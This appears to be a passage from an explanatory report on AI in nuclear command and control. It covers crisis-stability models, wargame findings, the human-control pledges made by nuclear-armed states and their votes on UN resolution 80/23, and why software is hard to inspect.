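A simple model shows how one state's equipment can change the incentives of both. Suppose a state in a crisis can either strike or wait. Let F be its loss if it strikes first, S its loss if the other side strikes first, and p its estimate of the chance that the other side will strike. If nobody strikes, it loses nothing. The expected loss from waiting is therefore pS, and the state strikes if

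pS > F

or, put differently, if p exceeds F / S. This is the earlier alarm threshold, F / (F + M), in another form, because the extra harm from waiting (M) equals S − F. All the numbers below are invented.

Suppose both states start with F = 80 and S = 100, and one then learns to track the other's missiles. It could destroy more of them in a first strike and would suffer less retaliation, so its F falls to 50. The other state would lose more in such an attack, so its S rises to 125.

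| | F | S | Strikes if p exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either state, before the tracking | 80 | 100 | 0.8 |
| The state with the tracking | 50 | 100 | 0.5 |
| Its rival | 80 | 125 | 0.64 |

Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called this threshold the "critical risk". His example was a proposal to put slow-reacting, unprotected American missiles in Europe. They would have done a lot of damage in an American first strike but would have been easy to destroy in a Soviet one, so they would have lowered both countries' thresholds. Ellsberg warned that a state with a low threshold might rationally strike on the ambiguous evidence that any warning system occasionally produces.

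The multiplier can also be put into numbers. Suppose each state starts with an estimate of 0.1 and adds a fraction b of the other's estimate, because a frightened rival is more likely to strike. Both estimates then settle at

p = 0.1 / (1 − b)

If b is 0.5, they settle at 0.2, well below any threshold in the table. If b is 0.8, they settle at 0.5. If b is 0.85, they settle at about 0.67, above the thresholds of both the tracking state and its rival. Tracking could also raise b, since the same amount of fear is more likely to push a state over a lower threshold.

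No leader has a reliable estimate of p, and real leaders can do more than strike or wait. They can telephone the other side, raise the alert level or make a limited attack. They may also refuse to kill millions of people, even if the calculation favours a strike. Ellsberg claimed only that his framework was "a machine for asking useful questions".

His full version also accounts for the harm a state suffers when it is losing a conventional war, even if nobody uses nuclear weapons. If W is that loss, the threshold becomes (F − W) / (S − W). With W = 40, the original threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.67, and the tracking state's falls from 0.5 to 0.17. Equipment that seemed tolerable in peacetime could therefore become very dangerous once its owner started losing.

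### A state that finds launchers and a state that hides them

Sending mobile missiles out of their garrisons during a crisis protects them but can look like preparation to fire. Switching on wartime communications can give the same impression, according to a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology (2024).

In the next table, the tracking state's software detects launchers leaving, and its officers raise their estimate of p from 0.2 to 0.6. Once the launchers have hidden, a first strike would destroy fewer of them, so F rises from 50 to 70, while S stays at 100.

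| | F | Strikes if p exceeds | Estimate of p | Model predicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Launchers in garrison | 50 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Wait |
| Launchers starting to leave | 50 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Strike |
| Launchers hidden | 70 | 0.7 | 0.6 | Wait |

Dispersal makes both states safer once it is complete, but the model predicts an attack during dispersal, when the attacker hardly needs to track anything because most of the launchers are still at known locations.

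The owner of the launchers could reduce the danger by sending some of them out regularly in peacetime, so that a departure would be weaker evidence of an attack. It might instead put more warheads on missiles that it can launch on warning. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) describes this response as likely if a rival shows that it can hunt launchers with drone swarms. A launcher crew that sees a drone overhead may not know whether it carries a camera or a bomb, and a faulty drone that crashed into a launcher might look like the start of an attack.

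### Two fast states and one ambiguous launch

Suppose that both states plan to launch on warning, and one fires four conventional missiles at the other's air base. Both use software to estimate the probability that a launch is nuclear, and both programs start at 10 per cent.

The attacker's engineers expect a nuclear war to begin with hundreds of missiles. Their program treats a launch of only four as 20 times less likely in a nuclear attack than in a conventional one, so the estimated chance that the attack is nuclear falls from 10 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. The defender's engineers think a nuclear war might start with a small warning strike. Their program treats four missiles as equally likely in either case, so the estimate stays at 10 per cent. The defender puts its launch crews on alert. The attacker's officers thought nobody could mistake four missiles for a nuclear attack, so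 they see no innocent reason for the alert and conclude that the defender is preparing to strike.

The two sides could have identical sensors. Tests of each program on its own might also find no fault, because each is consistent with the doctrine its engineers used.

In *Waltzing into uncertainty*, Zatsepina (2026) argues that Russian and Western ideas of deterrence differ enough to cause misunderstandings. Western deterrence mainly means threatening to respond. The Russian term, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to "restraining" or "holding back", and covers active steps to limit an opponent before it acts. Software based on Western assumptions could therefore classify a Russian move meant to restrain as an attack. Zatsepina's argument rests on doctrine and official statements, and she makes no claim about software Russia has deployed.

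Training data could also make two states' systems diverge. Experienced players in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, a wargame study, reasoned that a model trained on past deployments would rarely predict war, because extra surveillance flights have almost never led to it. The Arms Control Association worries instead that a model trained on thousands of simulated surprise attacks could treat a conventional strike as the prelude to a nuclear one. Both could happen in the same crisis if the two states trained their models differently.

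The two states may also differ in how much their people trust the software. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that users often trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after accidents, and only later about as much as it deserves. If one state's officers trusted their system too much and the other's trusted theirs too little, the first might act on a false alarm while the second dismissed a real one.

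### A fast state and a silent one

Suppose a state whose officials usually answer a crisis message within minutes faces one whose leaders meet as a committee and may not reply for hours. The fast state has software that estimates whether its rival is preparing an attack, and its engineers trained it on how their own government behaves. The software therefore assumes that a half-hour silence occurs 50 per cent of the time when a government is preparing an attack and 1 per cent of the time when it isn't. If its estimate that the rival is preparing an attack was 2 per cent beforehand, half an hour of silence raises it to about 50 per cent.

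But if the committee stays silent for half an hour in 50 per cent of cases whether or not it is preparing an attack, its silence is not evidence either way, and the estimate should still be 2 per cent.

The slow state can make the opposite mistake. If its own forces need days to get ready, its leaders may assume that a rival whose forces went on alert within ten minutes had been planning an attack for days, when software may simply have sent the alert order quickly.

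Silence can also occur without either side intending it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), based partly on interviews and an exercise, warns that poisoned data could paralyse decision-makers, who might delay every reply until someone had checked the facts. The fast state may even have caused the silence by attacking communications. Some players in the CSIS study worried that such an attack would cut off new information to the rival's models, so their advice would be outdated.

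A centralised system may also tempt an attacker. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that an opponent may have an incentive to escalate deliberately when a network depends on a few command centres. If the slow state knows this, it may delegate launch authority early in a crisis. The fast state could then face dozens of officers able to fire, rather than one slow committee.

### How conventional attacks can look nuclear

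Entanglement makes all of these misreadings more likely. In *Escalation through Entanglement*, Acton (2018) describes three ways in which a conventional attack on shared satellites, radars or communications could lead to nuclear war:

- Crisis instability: the victim fears that it will soon be unable to retaliate and fires while it still can.
- Misinterpreted warning: the victim mistakes a conventional attack on its command system for preparation for a nuclear one. In the model, its p rises.
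- The damage-limitation window: the victim believes it can still limit the harm from a nuclear war, for instance with missile defences, but expects to lose that ability as its sensors fail. Its F is lower today than it will be tomorrow, so it has a reason to act now.

The third can operate even if the victim knows the attack is conventional, so better intelligence about the attacker's intentions would not remove it.

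States with differently arranged networks may be particularly bad at predicting each other's reactions. Suppose one state sends nuclear orders over dedicated links, while its rival uses the same links for nuclear and conventional orders. Planners in the first state might treat the rival's relay station as a conventional target because the equivalent station at home has no nuclear role. Their software could contain the same assumption. The Arms Control Association warns that poorly trained software for planning conventional strikes might give too little weight to the nuclear risks that military staff would normally check.

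The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* argues that the American way of fighting makes attacks on an opponent's nuclear command more likely, even when Washington wants to prevent escalation. It adds that some states' doctrines now demand more of their command systems, so less damage can make those systems fail. An American planner might therefore consider an attack modest while the victim considers it crippling. When Russian and Chinese specialists contributed their own assessments of these risks, Dvorkin, Topychkanov and colleagues noted that the debate had long been almost entirely American.

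### Not knowing what the other side has automated

CSIS tested whether ignorance of a rival's AI makes people more aggressive. In early 2023, 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security led a fictional country in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. The organisers randomly divided them into groups and gave them the same briefing, except that some were told how much AI the rival used and others were told that this was unknown. The rival's scripted moves ended with conventional strikes on early-warning radars, satellites and bomber bases.

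Players who knew about the rival's AI and players who knew nothing about it did not differ significantly in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was, or in how much pressure they applied early in the crisis. But after the final round of strikes, the players who knew nothing about the AI chose significantly harsher conventional responses, arguing that a decisive blow would stop the war from growing. The players who knew about it preferred limited strikes that left the rival a way out.

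Players in the same room talked to one another, so their choices were not 29 independent observations. The players who knew about the rival's AI also knew it was about as advanced as their own, and that equality may have reassured them as much as the knowledge did. The rival followed a script, so it could not become more frightened in response to the players' actions. The experiment therefore measured one side's reaction to uncertainty but left out the feedback between the two sides that worried Schelling.

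A much larger study, *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), used wargames with 580 players and found that uncertainty about cyber weaknesses in nuclear systems created no immediate incentive to strike first. Together, the two studies suggest that ignorance is more likely to contribute to nuclear war indirectly, by making the conventional fighting harsher.

A state can try to show its opponent what it has automated. In a conventional wargame described in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), players gave their weapons more or less autonomy to signal resolve. Such a signal works only if the opponent notices and understands it. According to the report, machines will probably be worse than people at understanding these signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis. An opponent that doesn't know a state has an automatic retaliation system, like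 the one the Soviet Union considered, might blind that state's sensors to slow the war down and trigger the retaliation instead.

### When difference helps

Different systems may be less likely to fail together. Suppose each state's warning system raises a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. If both states bought software with the same flaw, their false alarms would fall on the same days. If their flaws were unrelated, both would have a false alarm on only 1 day in a million, but at least one would have a false alarm on about 2 days in 1,000, twice as often as with the shared flaw. Having different systems therefore helps if the calm state can reassure the alarmed one, but is harmful if the alarmed state launches on warning, because one mistaken launch is enough to start a war.

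A slow state can also interrupt the multiplier. If one state keeps its estimate of p at 0.1 however frightened the other becomes, the other's estimate settles at about 0.19 even with b at 0.85, rather than the 0.67 it reaches when both react. In RAND's wargame, the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, which supports the idea that speed is dangerous. But the slow state must be able to survive a first strike. Otherwise, its slowness may encourage a rival that hopes to destroy its weapons before the slow state decides.

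Some automation could make that patience safer. Software that rerouted orders around damaged links would help a state retaliate after an attack without helping it strike first. If this raised the rival's F from 80 to 95, the rival would strike only if p exceeded 0.95. If it also reduced the owner's S from 100 to 90, the owner's threshold would rise to about 0.89. Ellsberg recommended submarines and hardened missiles for the same reason, and Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, wanted forces that did not have to go off "like a match in a fireworks factory" at the first warning.

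States may also react less strongly to losing machines than to losing people. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, argues that drones can limit escalation in ways that crewed aircraft cannot. In the experiment, described in a War on the Rocks article, every group faced the same shootdown, but some heard that the aircraft was a drone and others that it had a crew. The groups that lost a drone escalated less. A government might well be as restrained after losing an uncrewed spy plane, but probably not if the drone had been following nuclear launchers.

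### Would similar systems be safer?

Two states with identical launch-on-warning systems would both have to decide within minutes, and the same flaw could cause false alarms in both, whereas states with quite different submarines and command networks could both have time to wait. Similarity might make a rival's behaviour easier to predict, but whether either state gains by hurrying matters more. Equal numbers of launchers don't guarantee safety. An attacker able to destroy 90 per cent of a rival's launchers would leave 1 out of 10, but 20 out of 200. Schelling, in *The strategy of conflict*, pointed out that concern about surprise attack can therefore favour allowing more missiles, where disarmament would usually call for fewer.

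Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, expect states to keep using AI differently, so they propose a common safety standard instead of a common design. Each state would keep the risk of an accidental launch below, for example, 1 in 10 million a year. Engineers would check this by multiplying the chances that each safeguard fails. Suppose software reports a non-existent attack once in 100 years, backup systems miss the error 1 time in 100, officers miss it 1 time in 10, and leaders then order a launch 1 time in 100. The annual risk would be 1 in 10 million, which is at the limit.

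This method, borrowed from nuclear power regulation, suits errors that begin inside one state's system. It would probably miss the danger from launchers leaving their garrisons, because no component fails in either country. One state correctly sends out its launchers, the other correctly detects them, and both become more frightened. To find such risks, engineers would have to analyse the two systems together, which would require rivals to share some of their most secret information.

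States need less shared information to exercise restraint in particular functions. The table lists some possible restraints, their effects in the model, and what a state would give up.

| Restraint | Main effect | Cost to the state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not hunting the rival's nuclear launchers | Keeps the state's own F high, so it has less reason to strike first | Less ability to limit damage in a nuclear war |
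| Not attacking warning sensors or nuclear command links | Keeps the rival's p from rising | A harder conventional war, if those systems also serve conventional forces |
| Requiring a person to pass warnings to the command system | Makes it harder for a false alarm to become an order | Some of the few minutes before impact |
| Not launching on warning | Gives the rival less reason to fear a mistaken launch | Missiles that an attack would destroy in their silos |

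The Arms Control Association recommends the third measure as a "firebreak" between warning and command. Kimball also wants states to move away from prompt retaliation and build automated firebreaks to block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. Schelling argued in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, a Cold War essay reprinted in 2005, that cooperating with an enemy against surprise attack is compatible with a serious military policy. A state can benefit when its rival feels less pressure to fire, even if it does not trust that rival.

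A state can require its warnings to go through a person, or give up launching on warning, without waiting for its rival to do the same. Either measure makes the state's own mistakes less likely to start a war. But a promise not to hunt the rival's launchers would calm the rival only if the rival believed it, and the state would still have the satellites and software needed to break that promise.

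## What have states promised about human control, and could anyone check?

Several nuclear-armed states have promised, alone or together, to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. The promises are worded similarly but cover different parts of the command system, and none gives other states a right to inspect anything.

### From one decision to the whole system

In a 2022 joint working paper, the United States, Britain and France promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations*. Like the American Nuclear Posture Review of the same year, the paper covers warning and advice as well as the order to use nuclear weapons, but only where a government considers an action critical.

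The United States first tried to persuade others to adopt this rule. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, reports that the 2023 draft of an American-led declaration on military AI included it, but the published version does not. The wording returned in the "Blueprint for Action" from the 2024 summit on responsible military AI (REAIM) in Seoul. The United States endorsed the Blueprint, which calls human control over these actions "especially crucial" but is not binding. Kimball writes that the REAIM process, which held its third summit in A Coruña in 2026, now lacks American, Russian and Chinese support and covers too many subjects to do much about nuclear operations.

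In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi made a narrower pledge, affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It covers only that decision, and it is the only one of these pledges that the United States made jointly with a nuclear rival.

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), its first on AI in nuclear command. The Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not they use AI. It also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that these systems will not start a decision on nuclear use by themselves. Resolutions of this kind are recommendations, even when they use the word "demands".

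The table applies the four texts to the main functions, on a plain reading of their words.

| Text | Warning and advice | Choice of targets | Decision to launch | Carrying out the order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three-power paper, 2022 | If "critical" | If "critical" | Yes | If "critical" |
| Seoul Blueprint, 2024 | If "critical" | If "critical" | Yes | If "critical" |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | No | No | Yes | No |
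| UN resolution, 2025 | Yes, but to what degree is unclear | Only if done within the command system | Yes | Yes, but to what degree is unclear |

The gap in warning and advice is the most serious because an AI system could still give a false warning to the person who decides, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out. The gap is also growing in practice. In a March 2026 statement to Congress, quoted by Kimball, STRATCOM's commander described AI and machine learning as "now integral" to the command's mission, for analysing large streams of data. The statement does not show that AI is used in nuclear warning, but a pledge limited to the launch decision would permit that use.

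Even a pledge that covers targeting may not protect much if people approve targets too quickly. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (Ford, 2026) cites a report that Project Maven, a Pentagon targeting program, lets an operator approve up to 80 conventional targets an hour, compared with 30 without it. At those rates, a person is still in the loop but has 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. Ford, a former American arms control official, says he cannot judge from outside whether Maven's operators are careless or better equipped.

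### How the nuclear-armed states voted

Resolution 80/23 passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, report that all nuclear weapons states either opposed the resolution or abstained. China was not among the opponents, so it must have abstained. Pakistan did too, if that finding includes states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

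Most of the public reasons come from debates in the First Committee, which handles disarmament for the Assembly.

| State | Vote | Reasons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States, France, Britain | Against | Joint explanation of votes on nuclear resolutions, 31 October 2025 |
| Russia | Against | Too early without agreed definitions, and a matter for wider talks among nuclear-armed states |
| Israel, North Korea | Against | None in the debates of 30 October and 3 November |
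| China | Abstained | None in those debates |
| India | Abstained | Concepts unclear, possible benefits overlooked |
| Pakistan | Probably abstained | None in those debates |

Russia made the most detailed objection, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Its delegate argued that states have not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means, so any pledge would be speculative and open to different readings. He also objected to separating AI from the rest of strategic stability, which for Russia includes the overall balance of forces.

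The point about definitions is fair, since even experts disagree about whether rule-based missile warning counts as AI. But Russia's own pledges also leave terms undefined. In its May 2026 report to the NPT review conference, which Kimball quotes, Russia said that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons". That wording is at least as open to interpretation as the text Russia rejected.

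India's delegate said in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) that humans would decide on nuclear use. India abstained because it thinks AI could also improve nuclear command and that states should not stigmatise a whole technology. Japan, an American ally without nuclear weapons, abstained for a similar reason. Switzerland voted in favour but thought one paragraph confused ordinary digital failures with weaknesses specific to AI.

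France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), on behalf of all three Western nuclear powers, describes the NPT as the foundation for a world without nuclear weapons. A comparison of the texts suggests that the three may have objected to the AI resolution because it demanded human control over entire command systems, while they had promised control over "critical" actions. They do not all object to the UN discussing military AI, since France and Britain neither opposed nor abstained on a general resolution on the subject, which the Assembly adopted the same day by 167 votes to 5. The United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea opposed both resolutions.

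The sponsors had tried to make the nuclear text acceptable. Mexico introduced it and told the committee that the text would create no new process and cost nothing. The preamble cites the existing pledges of China, the United States, France and Britain, but none of the four voted for it. Egypt complained that Mexico had given up much of its ambition to seek agreement, and that the nuclear-weapon states had still "elected to turn their back".

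### Talks in 2026

The 2026 NPT review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome. The last draft called for "constructive dialogue" among the five recognised nuclear-weapon states that could help future arms control. The American report to the conference, as quoted by Kimball, promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions. The Trump administration renewed the 2022 promise but dropped the word "critical". Taken literally, the new wording would require a person at steps that warning software has performed alone for decades, so officials presumably do not read it that way.

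In February 2026, an American official suggested extending arms talks to all five nuclear-weapon states, SpaceWar reported. China replied that its arsenal was not "in the same league" as the largest ones and that asking it to join three-way talks with the United States and Russia was unfair. At the review conference, the United States said it had proposed talks on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing. Talks on risk reduction could cover AI. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) appeared alongside a November news report that the five states had consulted, but they may not have discussed AI.

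China has been more open to two-way talks. It met American officials to discuss nuclear risks in November 2023, but according to a paper from the John Quincy Adams Society (2025), progress after the Biden–Xi statement stalled because Beijing set preconditions, including concessions on Taiwan. In September 2026 Axios reported that the two countries had agreed to hold an AI dialogue, and the United States announced a channel for AI incidents. Neither arrangement necessarily covers nuclear command. The channel might be for civilian accidents, such as an AI agent that breaks into a foreign company's network. It would help with a false missile alarm only if both governments connected it to officers who could answer within minutes and agreed beforehand that a warning error counts as an AI incident.

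UN talks on autonomous weapons would not fill the gap either. The Future of Life Institute notes that a measure under the convention where they take place would cover only conventional weapons.

### Why software is harder to inspect than missiles

Kimball proposes that the five recognised nuclear powers freeze their strategic launchers at current numbers, which he puts at fewer than 800 each for the United States and Russia, about 550 for China, and about 96 for France and Britain together. States could check much of this with their own satellites, because silos and submarines are large and take years to build. Software would be harder to check, because satellites can't see it and engineers can copy or replace it in minutes. The Federation of American Scientists warns that countries may have no way to verify human control of one another's nuclear weapons.

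If a state did allow foreign inspectors into a command post, they could record a digital fingerprint of the warning software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it on a later visit. A match would show that the file was the same, but not that the command post had used it between visits or that there was no other program in a bunker elsewhere. A state could also keep an automatic function switched off until a crisis, as the Soviet Union planned to do with Perimeter.

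Inspections would also expose military secrets. To show that a person must approve each warning, a state would have to reveal which messages reach that person, over which links, and what happens if the links fail. An enemy could use this information to plan an attack on the command system.

Even with complete access to a machine learning model, neither inspectors nor its owner could tell how it would behave on unfamiliar inputs. Shanahan writes that no current model or simulation can capture the complexity of the whole American nuclear command enterprise during a real crisis. A government might therefore sincerely promise human control that its officers would turn out not to have.

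### What an uncheckable promise is worth

Ford calls the Biden–Xi statement "low-hanging fruit", because no national leader is likely to want a computer to make the decision to use nuclear weapons. A promise that requires no sacrifice is weak evidence of intent. Suppose that half of all states intend to keep people in control, and that 90 per cent of those states and 60 per cent of the others would promise to do so. A promise would raise the chance that a state intends to keep people in control only from 50 to 60 per cent. A refusal would lower it to 20 per cent, but only if states had no unrelated reasons to refuse. India abstained but said that people would decide, so its vote is weak evidence of its intentions.

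Ford, an experienced official, suggests that once an all-out nuclear war has begun, there may be "some logic" in letting AI find and attack the enemy's remaining nuclear weapons without human approval, because speed would matter more than judgement. He acknowledges that this would be inconsistent with what Biden and Xi agreed, so a military that took their statement seriously could not plan for it.

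A promise can also have effects inside the government that makes it. Engineers can cite it when they write requirements, legislators can ask how the armed forces apply it, and a later leader who wants to abandon it may have to say so. These effects are stronger where officials can question the military openly, so a promise from Washington or London probably means more than the same promise from Pyongyang. Australia gave a related reason for supporting the UN resolution, saying it signals that nuclear-armed states are expected to explain their policies.

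### What the proposed measures would cover

Some proposals would restrict software, while others would limit the harm from software that nobody can inspect.

| Measure | What it could cover | What a rival could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National fail-safe reviews | Every function | That a review took place, but little of what it found |
| Exchanges on definitions and failures | Whatever states agree to discuss | Accounts of old incidents, against published records |
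| No connection between warning software and launch systems | Warning and launch | Very little without access to command posts |
| No AI in nuclear targeting | Targeting | Almost nothing |
| Independent sensors | Warning | The number and type of satellites and radars |
| Notification of launches and exercises | Warning | Whether events match the notice |
| Hotlines | Misunderstandings after an alarm | Whether someone answers |
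| Longer decision times | Warning, advice and decision | Changes to forces, but not orders to wait |

The Nuclear Threat Initiative recommends that all nuclear-armed states conduct fail-safe reviews, which cover more than the other measures and don't require agreement from other states. The organisation says that people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations and many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI, so a review team would need both kinds of expertise. It also doubts that human control means much if leaders rely on AI assessments because they lack time to do anything else.

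Reviewers could measure this by inserting false machine-generated warnings into exercises and counting how many the officers approve. Twenty warnings would be too few, because officers who approve 1 false warning in 10 would still have about a 12 per cent chance of catching all 20. To rule out an error rate that high with 95 per cent confidence, the officers would have to catch 29 in a row. Officers may also be more suspicious in an exercise than on an ordinary shift, so their real error rate could be higher. A government could publish the method without publishing the results. Kimball wants independent audits and regular reports by military officials, and suggests that nuclear-armed states report to a standing group of government experts.

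Exchanges on definitions would address Russia and India's shared complaint. The experts could begin with what the software does instead of trying to define AI. For example, they could ask each state whether any program may discard a sensor report before a person sees it. That question applies both to a neural network and to the rule-based filter that failed to remove reflected sunlight in 1983. Old failures would be a good subject because much of the information is already public and the equipment is obsolete. Recent failures would be more useful, but disclosing one might reveal a weakness that the state had not yet fixed.

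Kimball wants AI used in early warning kept physically disconnected from launch authority, and AI-assisted software banned from choosing nuclear targets. Physical separation would stop a false alarm from launching a missile directly, but a leader could still believe the alarm and order a launch. Ford's essay contains a serious objection to the ban on targeting software. He believes an American president with a few minutes to respond has a limited menu of prepared strikes and little chance of changing it. A well-designed tool might let the president remove targets near a city, for example, and see the likely effect on casualties. The ban would leave the president with the rigid menu. But a rival could not tell whether the United States also meant to use the tool to target mobile launchers.

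### Measures for unlike systems

The same rule can constrain some states much more than others. Suppose all nuclear-armed states agreed to spend at least one minute checking any machine-generated warning before passing it on. That minute would take up a seventh of the time an American president has to deliberate on Blair's timeline. On the earlier estimate, it would take up all the time Chinese leaders would have if they wanted to launch before a missile 15 minutes away arrived. France and Britain, which can wait for the first explosions, would lose almost nothing. China would have reason to see the rule as an American attempt to take away an option the United States would keep.

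Notification is easier to agree on because it does not depend on how either side's command system works. With advance notice of the Soviet training launch in March 1980, American officers would have known what their sensors had detected. Notice would also help explain why mobile launchers were leaving their garrisons for an exercise. Notices are of little use once a war has started, because nobody announces a real attack, and a state might announce an exercise to disguise an attack.

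Hotlines can work between states with different systems if the two sides discuss those differences first. A government that decides by committee could warn its rival that a silence of several hours is normal. The rival's engineers could then correct any software that treats silence as a sign of attack. North Korea and the United States could do this without trusting each other or revealing anything about their software.

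A state can buy independent sensors on its own, and its rival has some reason to welcome them because they make a launch on a false alarm less likely. But they are expensive, and they would help India or Pakistan much less than the United States because missiles between the two countries arrive so quickly. Better sensors may also encourage a state to adopt launch on warning, as China appears to be doing.

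Longer decision times would help with every kind of software, including software that outsiders don't know about. They would mainly disadvantage states whose weapons might not survive an attack, although even the United States, which has missile submarines, keeps its land-based missiles on alert. A Chinese or Russian leader who fears for mobile launchers could reasonably ask what the United States would do in return about tracking them. This is the strongest part of Russia's case for discussing AI together with the wider balance of forces, but the case is weakened because those wider talks are hardly taking place. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026, and Kimball reports that the major nuclear powers have not held sustained discussions on how each would put human control into practice.
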